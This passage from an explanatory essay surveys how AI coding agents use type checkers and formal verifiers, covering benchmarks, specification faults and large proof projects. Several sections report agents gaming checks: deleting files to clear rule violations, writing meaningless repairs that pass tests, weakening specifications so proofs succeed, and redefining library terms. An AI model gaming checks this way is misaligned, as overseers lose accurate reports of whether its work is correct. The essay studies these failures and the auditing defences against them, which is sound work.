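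Pohle ran the system on two private server projects with 81,000 lines in total, using ten copies of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents handled all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, work that had previously taken an experienced developer a full working day. They suppressed most of the errors, leaving 409 suppression comments. Pohle judged 26 of these avoidable, for example where an agent had silenced a bug everywhere it appeared instead of at its source.

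That is about 5 suppressions per 1,000 lines, compared with 10 at Stripe and 4 at Yelp, although Stripe's conversion had to supply types that the first phase doesn't require. At the same speed and cost per line, Stripe's 3.7 million lines would take about 15 hours and cost around $1,100. A codebase that size has more dependencies between files, so this is a guess at best. An agent would also save less time than these figures suggest, because Stripe spent most of its time on the conversion program and Yelp much of its time waiting for busy code owners. An agent could replace much of the work on the program, but somebody still has to decide what to do about each marked bug.

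A script could make the same comparison for Dafny, which also erases its proofs, and confirm that an agent told to add proofs had added nothing else.

### Do agents solve more tasks with types?

The 94 percent figure does not measure whether agents finish more work in typed code, as Nazarova (2026) points out in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*. Evil Martians, the software consultancy Nazarova runs, looked for an answer in public benchmarks built from real problems in open-source projects. Across ten languages, agents solved about 65 percent of tasks in both typed and dynamic languages when the tasks were equally difficult. After the consultancy corrected wrong language labels, agents did no better in TypeScript than in JavaScript in any of three benchmarks.

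One reason may be that the agents hardly used the checker, running TypeScript's compiler in only one run out of ten. So the consultancy also did a more direct test, with 104 runs on one Ruby on Rails application in three versions: plain Ruby, Ruby with Sorbet (a type checker), and Ruby with RBS (Ruby's own format for type signatures). The agents were told to check types, and they did. They solved 57 to 61 percent of the tasks with the type tools and 58 percent without, and the tools took up 20 to 28 percent of their time.

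This is a better design than comparing languages, because the application stays the same. But if the runs were spread evenly, each version had only about 35, so a real difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. The consultancy also has ties to Ruby, a dynamic language. It built an agent benchmark that, according to the Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026), the foundation commissioned. The consultancy has published every run and script.

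In March 2026 Yusuke Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, measured time and cost instead. As Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, describes, Claude Code wrote a small version of the version-control program Git and then extended it, 20 times in each of 15 language setups, or 600 runs in all. Some of the averages were:

| Setup | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 75 seconds | $0.38 |
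| Python with mypy in strict mode | 125 seconds | $0.57 |
| Ruby | 73 seconds | $0.36 |
| Ruby with Steep, a type checker | 187 seconds | $0.84 |
| JavaScript | 81 seconds | $0.39 |
| TypeScript | 133 seconds | $0.62 |

All but three runs passed their tests, so the experiment can't show whether types make programs more correct. The agents could run the tests at will, which left few errors for a type checker to find. Endoh admits to a bias towards Ruby and agrees that types might be worthwhile in larger programs.

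Some of the extra cost may come from unfamiliarity, because models have seen far less code for Steep than for mypy. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared Python with three statically typed languages on problems of equal difficulty and found that agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile when using languages they knew less well. OCaml, the least common of the four, needed the most output tokens per solved problem with the models Gemma, Qwen and GLM. Java needed fewer than Python with Gemma but more with the other two, so the difference between typed and dynamic languages doesn't explain the results by itself.

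### When the checker's errors help

Most benchmark tasks have little to do with types. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, planted type errors on purpose. They took ten correct programs in Shplait, a small typed teaching language, and made six broken copies of each, every copy with one type error. An agent running a fairly small open model then tried to repair them with one of four kinds of feedback:

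| Feedback | What the agent saw before the code type-checked |
|---|---|
| Minimal | The two types that conflicted, and usually no location |
| Nearest location | Also the place where the checker noticed the conflict |
| Full | Also the chain of expressions that led the checker there |
| Tests only | No type errors, only failed tests |

Across 2,400 trials, the agent repaired more programs when the type errors were more detailed, and type errors appeared to help more than failed tests alone. In 21 of the 60 broken programs, the nearest location was misleading because it was on a different line from the mistake, in one case 44 lines away. Language designers keep error messages short because people skim them, but an agent doesn't skim. Makers of verifiers, which often can't determine whether the code or the proof search is at fault, might also try longer messages for agents.

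When the agent did fix the type error, the program passed all its tests 97.9 percent of the time. Krishnamurthi and Flatt see this as some support for the saying that if a program type-checks, it probably works. But each program was correct except for one small edit, so the obvious repair was often to undo it. An agent writing new code has many more ways to produce a program that type-checks but is wrong.

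In an earlier version of the experiment, some of the planted errors were in code that no test ran. The agent could replace that code with anything of the right type, such as the number 42, and the meaningless repair would pass both the checker and the tests. Krishnamurthi and Flatt now require every planted error to make at least five tests fail.

Checkers for other kinds of rules have the same problem. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports that giving agents an external checker's findings raised the rate at which they repaired violations of a project's design rules by 43 to 48 percentage points, a far larger effect than any of the type experiments found. But agents often removed a violation by deleting the file that contained it, which also removed the feature, and a simple count of remaining violations scored that as a success.

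*Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), from the team behind Meta's Python type checker Pyrefly, provides the most direct evidence on gradual adoption. It compares agents working with and without a type checker on two benchmarks. On Meta's own code, which is well annotated, the checker raised the success rate from about 80 to 84 percent, and the agents generally finished faster. On open-source projects with low type coverage, there was no meaningful gain. The checker reported errors in nearby code that were unrelated to the task, and the agents went off to fix them.

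The two benchmarks differed in checkers and models as well as coverage, and the team doesn't give the number of tasks behind the four-point gain. Even so, old errors plausibly distract the agent, and a baseline should reduce the distraction by hiding them. A team that phases in proofs could likewise show an agent only the failures that its own change caused.

The checker worked best when it ran after every edit and its result arrived as a separate message. When it ran only once, at the end of a task, the models never went back to fix anything. Telling the models that a checker existed usually wasn't enough to make them use it, which may explain some of Nazarova's results, though not the Rails test, where the agents did check types. Slow verifiers could be a problem for agents as well as people, because a proof that takes ten minutes can't run after every edit.

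### What a solve rate leaves out

A benchmark task ends when the tests pass, and those tests target the requested change, but tests in ordinary projects cover changes less well. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that in 64.8 percent of agents' Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Tests also missed 81 percent of the error-handling code in Python and 86 percent in Java. A type checker examines lines that no test runs, so types could help more in a real project than on a benchmark.

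Problems that appear after the merge don't affect a solve rate either. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) studies one company's codebase before and after a switch from a cloud model to one running on the company's own machines. The share of commits that were fixes rose from 48.4 to 86.8 percent in the Python code and from 41.7 to 63.3 percent in the TypeScript code. The paper attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to its compiler, which caught some of the new model's mistakes before anyone committed them. If so, types can partly compensate for a weaker model. But this is one codebase, the gap between the two languages wasn't statistically significant in either period, and the Python and TypeScript code probably did different jobs.

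Of the problems that *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found in AI-written commits, 89.3 percent were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but aren't bugs, and only 6.0 percent were correctness issues. Common problems in Python included careless exception handling and trouble with dynamic types, which tests would seldom flag.

In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. In experiments with human programmers, types helped most with unfamiliar code written by someone else, which is what a reviewer of an agent's code always faces. None of the agent studies measured whether reviewers work faster or catch more mistakes when the code has types. The benefit, if there is one, would depend on how often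 those types are `any`.

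## Benchmarks of AI-written specifications and proofs

A coding agent can satisfy a type checker with types that rule out very little. An agent that writes its own specifications can satisfy a verifier in the same way, so it matters who wrote the specification in a benchmark. Researchers test three tasks, shown here for `FindMax`, the Dafny method that returns the position of the largest item:

| Task | What the agent receives | What the agent writes |
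|---|---|---|
| Proof | The specification and the loop | The two `invariant` lines |
| Code and proof | The method's name, types, and `requires` and `ensures` lines | The loop and its invariants |
| Specification | "Return the position of the largest item" | The `requires` and `ensures` lines |

The verifier can grade the first two tasks because the agent can't change the specification, but it can't grade the third because it can't compare a specification with an English sentence.

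### Proving code against a given specification

In 2025, models' success at writing verified code depended heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that models writing both code and proof solved 82.2 percent of the problems in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. Dafny automates many proof steps. A Verus proof also has to deal with Rust's machine integers, for example by showing that `index + 1` doesn't overflow. Lean probably did worst because the models had learned it mainly from mathematics. When models only had to write the proof, the best score in Dafny had already risen from 68 percent in mid-2024 to 89 percent.

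Lean results have since caught up a good deal. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that in 2025 nine models together solved 25.4 percent of the 189 short Lean problems in Verina. In *P³* (2026), an ordinary agent with Lean's tools solved 68.8 percent, and one that planned the program and the proof together solved 74.6 percent. Verina doesn't limit running time, so agents sometimes passed with programs too slow to use. The specification of `FindMax` also leaves running time unlimited.

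Agents also do well on proofs from real projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested them on 100 theorems from 11 Lean projects, which cover compilers, type systems and similar software. Lwin didn't test the other 400 theorems in the collection. Claude Code and Codex proved between 93 and 100 of the theorems tested, for roughly $0.70 to $1.60 each. An earlier system built on Gemini 3 Pro had proved 65. The program that runs the model also matters, since the same model proved 93 theorems in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode. In pure mathematics, Lwin's own system proved all 672 university competition problems in PutnamBench.

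Whole repositories are still harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) contains 43 repositories adapted from real software, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. Agents had to write every function and prove every specification. The best agent finished 27 repositories, and every agent failed on the same ten, even when given the code. Most of the unsolved specifications concerned several modules at once, such as a rule that all parts of a protocol must preserve. Agents tried to prove each one separately instead of first building a library of shared intermediate results. A team that asks agents to verify one function at a time may therefore make quick progress and then stall at the properties that connect its modules.

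### When the reference answer is wrong

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines writing specifications, code and proofs in 161 short problems. The agent reads a description, writes a specification in Lean, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes the code and proves that it satisfies the reference specification. In the original tests, no system completed more than one problem.

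A year later, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on CLEVER, and the best completed 59 of the 161 problems. Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark. They found errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In another 13 problems, the description had a second reasonable reading that the reference rejected. For instance, "Return the position of the largest item" could mean either position in the list `[3, 3]`.

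Sosso and colleagues then excluded the four problems that no agent could complete and accepted any defensible specification, even if it didn't match the reference. On that basis, the best agent completed 151 of 157 problems. The agent itself judged which specifications were defensible, although the researchers inspected its reasoning.

One common mistake, found in 15 of the references, was an "and" in place of an "if". For `find_max` it would look like this, where `IsPosOfMax` means that the result is the position of a largest item:

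```
items.length > 0 ∧ IsPosOfMax items (find_max items)     wrong
items.length > 0 → IsPosOfMax items (find_max items)     right
```

A specification has to hold for every list. The wrong version states that every list has at least one item. No code can satisfy it, because the empty list has no items whatever `find_max` does. The right version constrains `find_max` only on lists that have items.

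Having a person write the specification doesn't guarantee a good one. People wrote the reference specifications in CLEVER, and some were impossible to satisfy while others were too weak. An impossible specification is easy to notice because every proof fails, but a proof against a weak one usually succeeds. The strongest agent proved its code correct against 34 of the faulty specifications.

### Four faulty specifications of a search

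In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested the third task without reference specifications. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked agents to write only the precondition and postcondition in Verus. They compiled each specification into a program that returns yes or no, and ran it on examples of valid and invalid inputs and of right and wrong answers. Many of the examples came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

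They illustrate the possible faults with a simple search. Given a sorted list and a number `k`, the program should return the first position of `k`, or −1 if `k` is absent. The last column below, added here, shows whether a correct binary search would fail verification and so alert the programmer.

| Faulty specification | Example that exposes the fault | Does the proof fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The list must be strictly increasing | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | No |
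| The list may be in any order | Accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 | Yes |
| The result must be a position that holds `k` | Rejects −1, the right answer when `k` is absent | Yes |
| Any position that holds `k` will do | Accepts position 3 for 20, although the first is position 1 | No |

A failed proof exposes the second and third faults, where the specification requires too much of the code. The first and fourth require too little, since the first leaves out lists with repeated numbers and the fourth would also accept a program that returns the wrong position. An agent that keeps revising until the verifier accepts its work will therefore tend to correct the specifications that require too much and leave the others. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove instead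 of finding the bug. Their company sells verification services, but the point follows from how the agent is rewarded.

For 77.8 percent of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every example. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 percent, and three open models for between 21 and 26 percent. These models are several generations old, so current scores are probably higher. The more lasting result is that writing code and specifying it are different skills. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write Python solutions to 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification.

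### Accepted programs with weak specifications

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted. The benchmark supplied the code for each task, and a model wrote the specification and the proof. One specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. For the collection `[1, 2]` and `[3]`, it would accept `[9]`.

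Three kinds of check gave quite different pictures of how common such faults are:

| Check | Share of accepted programs that it flagged |
|---|---|
| Can Verus prove that the precondition is impossible or the postcondition always true? | 1.5% |
| Does the specification fail on any concrete example? | 23.6% |
| Does any attempt to prove it equivalent to a reference fail? | 53.2% |

The last figure is too high to use as an error rate because a verifier can fail to prove that two equivalent specifications are equivalent, and because some references were faulty. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. The 23.6 percent figure is better evidence, since a failed example usually shows exactly which input or output the specification gets wrong. Completely empty specifications, which a tool can identify by itself, were rare.

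Acceptance rates can also favour methods that write more empty specifications. With both methods using GPT-4o, Verus accepted AutoVerus's output for 77.0 percent of the tasks and StarVerus's for 73.4 percent. But about 13 percent of AutoVerus's postconditions were always true, and so specified nothing, compared with 0.4 percent of StarVerus's. A company that set a ratchet on the number of verified functions would have preferred AutoVerus.

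### How an impossible premise proves anything

Translating mathematics into Lean is closely related to writing specifications, and researchers have studied it for longer. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translation systems preserve mistakes. They collected 12,784 correct reasoning steps, used a language model to make each one wrong, and ran both versions through eight translation systems. A separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. If it could prove the translation of a wrong step, the translator had changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

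One of the correct steps says that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45. This follows because 3ˣ⁺² is 3ˣ × 9. The altered version says 51 instead of 45. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, translated the two steps roughly as follows:

```lean
theorem original (x : ℝ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 45
theorem altered  (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

In the first line, `x` is a real number, and the equation has a solution near 1.46. In the second, Kimina declared `x` to be a natural number, one of 0, 1, 2 and so on. The second theorem then has a valid proof:

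1. Suppose that `x` is a natural number and 3ˣ = 5.
2. If `x` is 0 or 1, then 3ˣ is 1 or 3. If `x` is 2 or more, then 3ˣ is at least 9.
3. So 3ˣ is never 5, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The proof never uses the number 51. The same four steps would prove that 3ˣ⁺² is 45, or that 0 equals 1. The theorem applies only to natural numbers that solve 3ˣ = 5, and none exist, so Lean correctly accepts it. The impossible precondition `a.Length < 0` lets any method body pass verification for the same reason.

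All four systems trained specially for translation corrected many of the wrong steps. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, also corrected wrong ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect the corrections are a side effect of training models to produce provable Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected wrong steps significantly less often. The test detects only some unfaithful translations, since a system that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

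Impossible premises can also help find faulty statements. If a problem has only one right answer but its formal version can be proved with two different answers, the formal version is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies this test to 626 problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and flags 1.8 percent of them. A team could test software similarly by asking an agent to prove that a function returns two different results for the same input. If the agent succeeds, the premises contradict each other.

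### Statements that compile but mean something else

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how far compiling overstates a translation's quality. They gave several systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Of the translations by an agent built on GPT-5.2, 87.2 percent compiled but only 57.7 percent were faithful. Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5 and 60.5 percent from an earlier version of the paper.

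Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test and agreed that 54 were wrong. One of the 54 concerned a set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses. Such a set must contain the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of those as zero. Under that definition, the set that contains only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the translated theorem is false. Anyone who reads a specification therefore has to know the library's conventions as well as its notation.

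Compiler feedback helped the agent produce more faithful translations, but also more that compiled without being faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were faithful. When the agent could run Lean and read the error messages, 203 compiled and 127 were faithful, so the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. Type errors have a similar effect when a coding agent responds to them by writing `object` everywhere.

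Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, and GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83 percent of each model's translations, compared with 21 percent of its own. A review by two strong models concluded that only 4 of the 54 rejected translations that compiled were real errors, and that most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it reviewed its own work, and both models may have seen these public textbooks in training. Even so, translating a clearly stated theorem seems to be a nearly solved problem, though requests for software are seldom as clear as a textbook theorem.

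### Describing a real system

Some teams verify a formal description of a system instead of its code. They often write it in TLA+, a language for stating how a system moves from one state to the next, then use a tool to explore the possible states. This works well for software that runs on many machines or threads at once, where bugs depend on timing. But the result applies to the real system only if the description matches the code.

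Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test whether AI can write such descriptions for eleven real pieces of software, from a simple lock in an operating system to the databases Etcd and Redis. The benchmark scores each description on four questions:

1. Is the syntax valid?
2. Does the description run without errors?
3. Does it allow the steps that the real system took in recorded runs?
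4. Does it satisfy properties the system should have, such as never letting two threads hold a lock at once?

In 2026 the team reran the benchmark with newer models and published the results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?* The models scored close to 100 percent on syntax, about 46 percent on matching the recorded runs, and 41 percent on satisfying the expected properties. Etcd uses a method called Raft to keep its copies of the data consistent. When the team asked Claude to describe how Etcd does this, Claude reproduced the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft. That specification was valid and ran without errors, but it had very little to do with Etcd.

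The AI-written description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, contained a subtler mistake. When a server changes its vote during a leader election, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote, but the description kept both. Any later step that counted votes could therefore reach a state that is impossible in ZooKeeper. A proof about the description might then fail because of a problem the real program doesn't have, or succeed without covering what the real program does.

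The scores are for models that wrote the description without being able to work in the code repository. Coding agents that could work there did better, and Specula, an agent built by the team that designed the benchmark, got full marks for matching the recorded runs and for the expected properties. Because the same team built both, this is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar systems would be. Recorded runs also leave gaps. In one test, no run used one kind of lock request, so the benchmark couldn't check that part of the description.

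### What auditors look for

Someone who receives a finished proof from an agent has to find out what the proof assumes and what it guarantees. Tools can identify most of the assumptions but only part of what is guaranteed.

| Problem | What a tool can do | What a reader must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved assumptions | List them and ban all but an approved few | Whether the approved ones are true |
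| An altered specification | Compare it with a locked copy | Whether the locked copy was right |
| Impossible preconditions | Try to prove that no input qualifies, or test a valid input | Whether the precondition excludes inputs that callers will send |
| Weak postconditions | Detect one that is always true, or test known wrong answers | Which answers are wrong, and what is missing |
| A description that differs from the code | Replay recorded runs | Whether the runs cover the important behaviour |

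Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any left by `sorry`. Lwin allowed only three standard axioms used in ordinary mathematics. Under the benchmark's own rules, Claude Code with Opus 5 proved all 100 theorems in its best run, but only 89 passed this stricter test. A proof inherits the unproved assumptions of any result it uses, and some results in these projects were themselves incomplete, so the failures were not necessarily the agent's fault. Counting uses of `sorry` in the agent's own file would miss such cases, much as counting suppression comments misses an import from an untyped library.

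Text comparison alone can't always detect an altered specification. Lean's mathematics library defines `IsGreatest` to mean that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. If an agent redefines `IsGreatest` to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a theorem about the largest item looks the same but holds for any item in the set. Lwin's system rejects new definitions that change the meaning of names in the theorem. Ye and colleagues instead copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, so edits elsewhere have no effect. They also look for `implemented_by`, a Lean marker that makes the program run different code from what the proof covers.

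Ye and colleagues also let agents report a faulty specification by proving that no code could satisfy it. These reports exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The option to report gives an agent an alternative to cheating, just as Pohle's AgenticTyper lets an agent suppress an error if it explains why.

Weak postconditions take the most human effort. One specification in *Vero* requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. By itself, it would accept a function that also deletes every other account. A tool can't report the missing rule unless someone has supplied a reference or an example that includes the other accounts. Other specifications in the benchmark may cover the gap, but a company's own code has only the specifications that somebody thought to write. It therefore helps readers of a specification to ask what the laziest or most harmful program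 that satisfies it would do.

Another AI model can do some of this reading. In Lwin's system, a second agent that hasn't seen the first one's work looks for weakened statements and impossible premises. But when Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191. False alarms become a bigger problem as the models writing the specifications improve. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly rejects 10 percent of good statements and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of the statements are bad, about four in five rejections are correct. If 1 percent are bad, only about one in twelve are, and people who investigate eleven false alarms for every real error may stop investigating. If the judge had to give a concrete example with each rejection, such as an input and a wrong output that the specification accepts, a tool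 could dismiss many false alarms before anyone reads them.

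## Field reports: machine-checked proofs for existing software

Existing software rarely comes with a specification, so anyone who wants to prove something about it has to find or write one first. The best-known early project, seL4, shows how much work this used to take. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory. According to figures Kleppmann quotes, each of its 8,700 lines of C needed 23 lines of proof and about half a working day.

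In their 2009 paper on the kernel, Gerwin Klein and colleagues attributed about nine of the 20 person-years to tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. But they had designed the kernel to be easier to verify, which nobody can do for a library that programs have relied on for twenty years. Tolmach and Klaus add that the specification alone took years of expert work, and a model that only writes proofs does not reduce that work.

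### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported a way to avoid most of the specification work. They took 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library comes with fuzz tests, small programs that pass whatever bytes they receive to one of the library's functions. For a C version of `find_max`, a fuzz test could look like this:

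```c
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    size_t count = size / sizeof(int);
    if (count == 0) return 0;
    int *items = malloc(count * sizeof(int));
    if (items == NULL) return 0;
    memcpy(items, data, count * sizeof(int));
    size_t best = find_max(items, count);
    assert(best < count);
    free(items);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with different bytes each time. It reports a bug if the program crashes, touches memory it shouldn't, or fails the `assert`. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a fuzzer that tried a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to test them all. Real fuzzers choose their inputs cleverly, but they can still miss a rare input that triggers a bug.

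EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes successful proofs for 239 fuzz tests. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

Agents that write their own specifications can make them easy to prove. Here the fuzz tests already existed, and the project converted them into formal statements automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That left Claude little opportunity to do so. The statements are still only as strong as the tests. A proof based on the test above would catch some mistakes and miss others:

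| Mistake | Would the proof fail? |
|---|---|
| The loop runs one step too far and reads past the end of the list | Yes |
| `find_max` returns a position outside the list | Yes, because of the `assert` |
| `<` typed for `>` | No |
| Another program passes an empty list, then reads the item at position 0 | No, because the test skips empty lists |

### Bugs, patches and 180 million lines

A proof attempt can expose a bug that fuzzing has missed. To prove that `find_max` stays inside the list, Claude has to show that `index` is less than `count` at every read, whatever the input. If one rare input breaks that condition, that step can't be proved, and the failure indicates where to look for the input. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used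 library for reading XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

If Claude had to patch a library, the proof covers the patched version. People who use the released version don't benefit until the maintainers accept the patch and publish it. Anthropic is releasing the proofs for tests that needed no changes, along with the specifications of tests that Claude could not prove. The 123 libraries are therefore the ones where Claude succeeded, out of a larger set.

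The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, but people still have to trust the statements being proved and the description of the computer that the proofs rely on.

The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's post lists fifteen authors, so even if all of them had worked full time for a month, the total would be little more than one person-year. That estimate excludes computing costs and any tools that existed before the project began. seL4's proof covers everything its code does, while these proofs cover only whether a program crashes, so comparing the labour involved overstates the newer project's advantage. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs and so has an interest in the result, but publishing them reduces that concern because anyone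 can rerun the checker.

### The computer in the proof

Claude proved its statements about compiled programs, so a compiler bug can't come between the proof and the program. But the proofs describe a simplified computer that few people use:

| | In the proofs | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V, an open design | Mostly x86 or ARM |
| Threads | One | Often several |
| Libraries | Built into the program | Usually loaded when the program starts |
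| Memory | A fixed amount | Varies |
| Input | Under 64 MB, through the fuzz test | Whatever callers send |
| Hardware | Behaves as described | Occasionally faulty |

A memory error in the C source will usually affect the program on every processor, so a proof for RISC-V is good evidence about the x86 version of the same library. It doesn't prove the x86 version safe, because that program contains different instructions and usually a different C library, the collection of basic functions that nearly every C program uses. Anthropic's proofs cover programs built with a small C library called musl, whereas most Linux systems use glibc.

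Leip (2026) compares the musl and glibc versions of `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Compiled for RISC-V, musl's version has 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. The glibc version that Leip's team had to handle has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, because programmers have tuned it by hand for speed. A simple C program with glibc on x86 also runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its own first line.

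Leip works at the security firm Zellic, which began a project with the company V12 in mid-September 2026 to prove properties of x86 programs directly. By the end of October they had a Lean proof that covers one program built with glibc from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes one processor model and a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash in glibc's start-up code before reaching its own code. Some of these assumptions are no more realistic than Anthropic's, but the team built the proof in about six weeks, for the type of processor that most servers use.

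### A weak property in many programs

Companies that adopted types raised coverage within one codebase, and some later tightened the rules. Anthropic and Theorem instead proved one weak property, the absence of crashes, for about two entry points in each of many programs. Crashing is a bug in almost any program, so nobody has to decide separately what each one should do.

A proof about the whole compiled program also avoids the internal boundaries that cause so much trouble in a type migration. It covers the library functions that the program calls, including musl's, whereas a type checker trusts declaration files. The remaining boundaries are where the program meets the operating system, the hardware and callers that behave differently from the fuzz test. But the proof applies only to that build. When a developer edits one line and recompiles, someone has to check the proof against the new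 program and possibly repair it.

Counting verified libraries can overstate coverage, much as counting Python repositories with at least one annotation overstates how much code is typed. A better measure would be the share of each library's functions that a proved test reaches, although it would not account for other callers that might use those functions differently.

The most important omission is wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks after the proofs, deals with logic bugs, which occur when software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and a no-crash proof doesn't rule them out. In the JavaScript study by Gao, Bird and Barr, mistakes in implementing the specification made up most of the bugs that types missed, and a no-crash proof would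 miss most of them too. Proving that a program never crashes is still more valuable in C than in Python, because a bad memory access in C can let an attacker take control of a machine, whereas in Python it normally raises an error.

Anthropic and Theorem also tried to prove stronger properties for a few targets. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal version of Python's rules. Those rules exist mainly as English text and as the behaviour of CPython, the standard interpreter, so a proof can't establish that the formal version is right. The project therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. That leaves roughly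 850 programs with different results, which OpenNET says came from known edge cases.

### A strong property in one program

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *AlphaProof Code*. At Google, they proved security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property, forward secrecy, means an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, means a conversation becomes private again after the attacker loses access. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, which nearly all phones use.

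| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | One microkernel | 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries | Signal's encryption library |
| What the proof covers | Everything in the kernel's specification | No crashes | Secrecy and authentication |
| Form of the code | C | RISC-V machine code | ARM machine code |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 180 million | 6.5 million |

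In the Signal project, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specification, so the agents couldn't succeed by weakening it. Galois, a verification company, had reported earlier in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By the Signal project, the person's work had shifted from the proofs to the specifications.

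The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which is three times the length of seL4's C code. Lean can't check those 26,000 lines against anything. Leip argues that much of this material has to be written only once, since a description of a processor serves every program that runs on it. On that view, the second messaging library should take much less work to verify than the first, although someone would still have to write and review its own security properties.

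### Proofs about a description of the code

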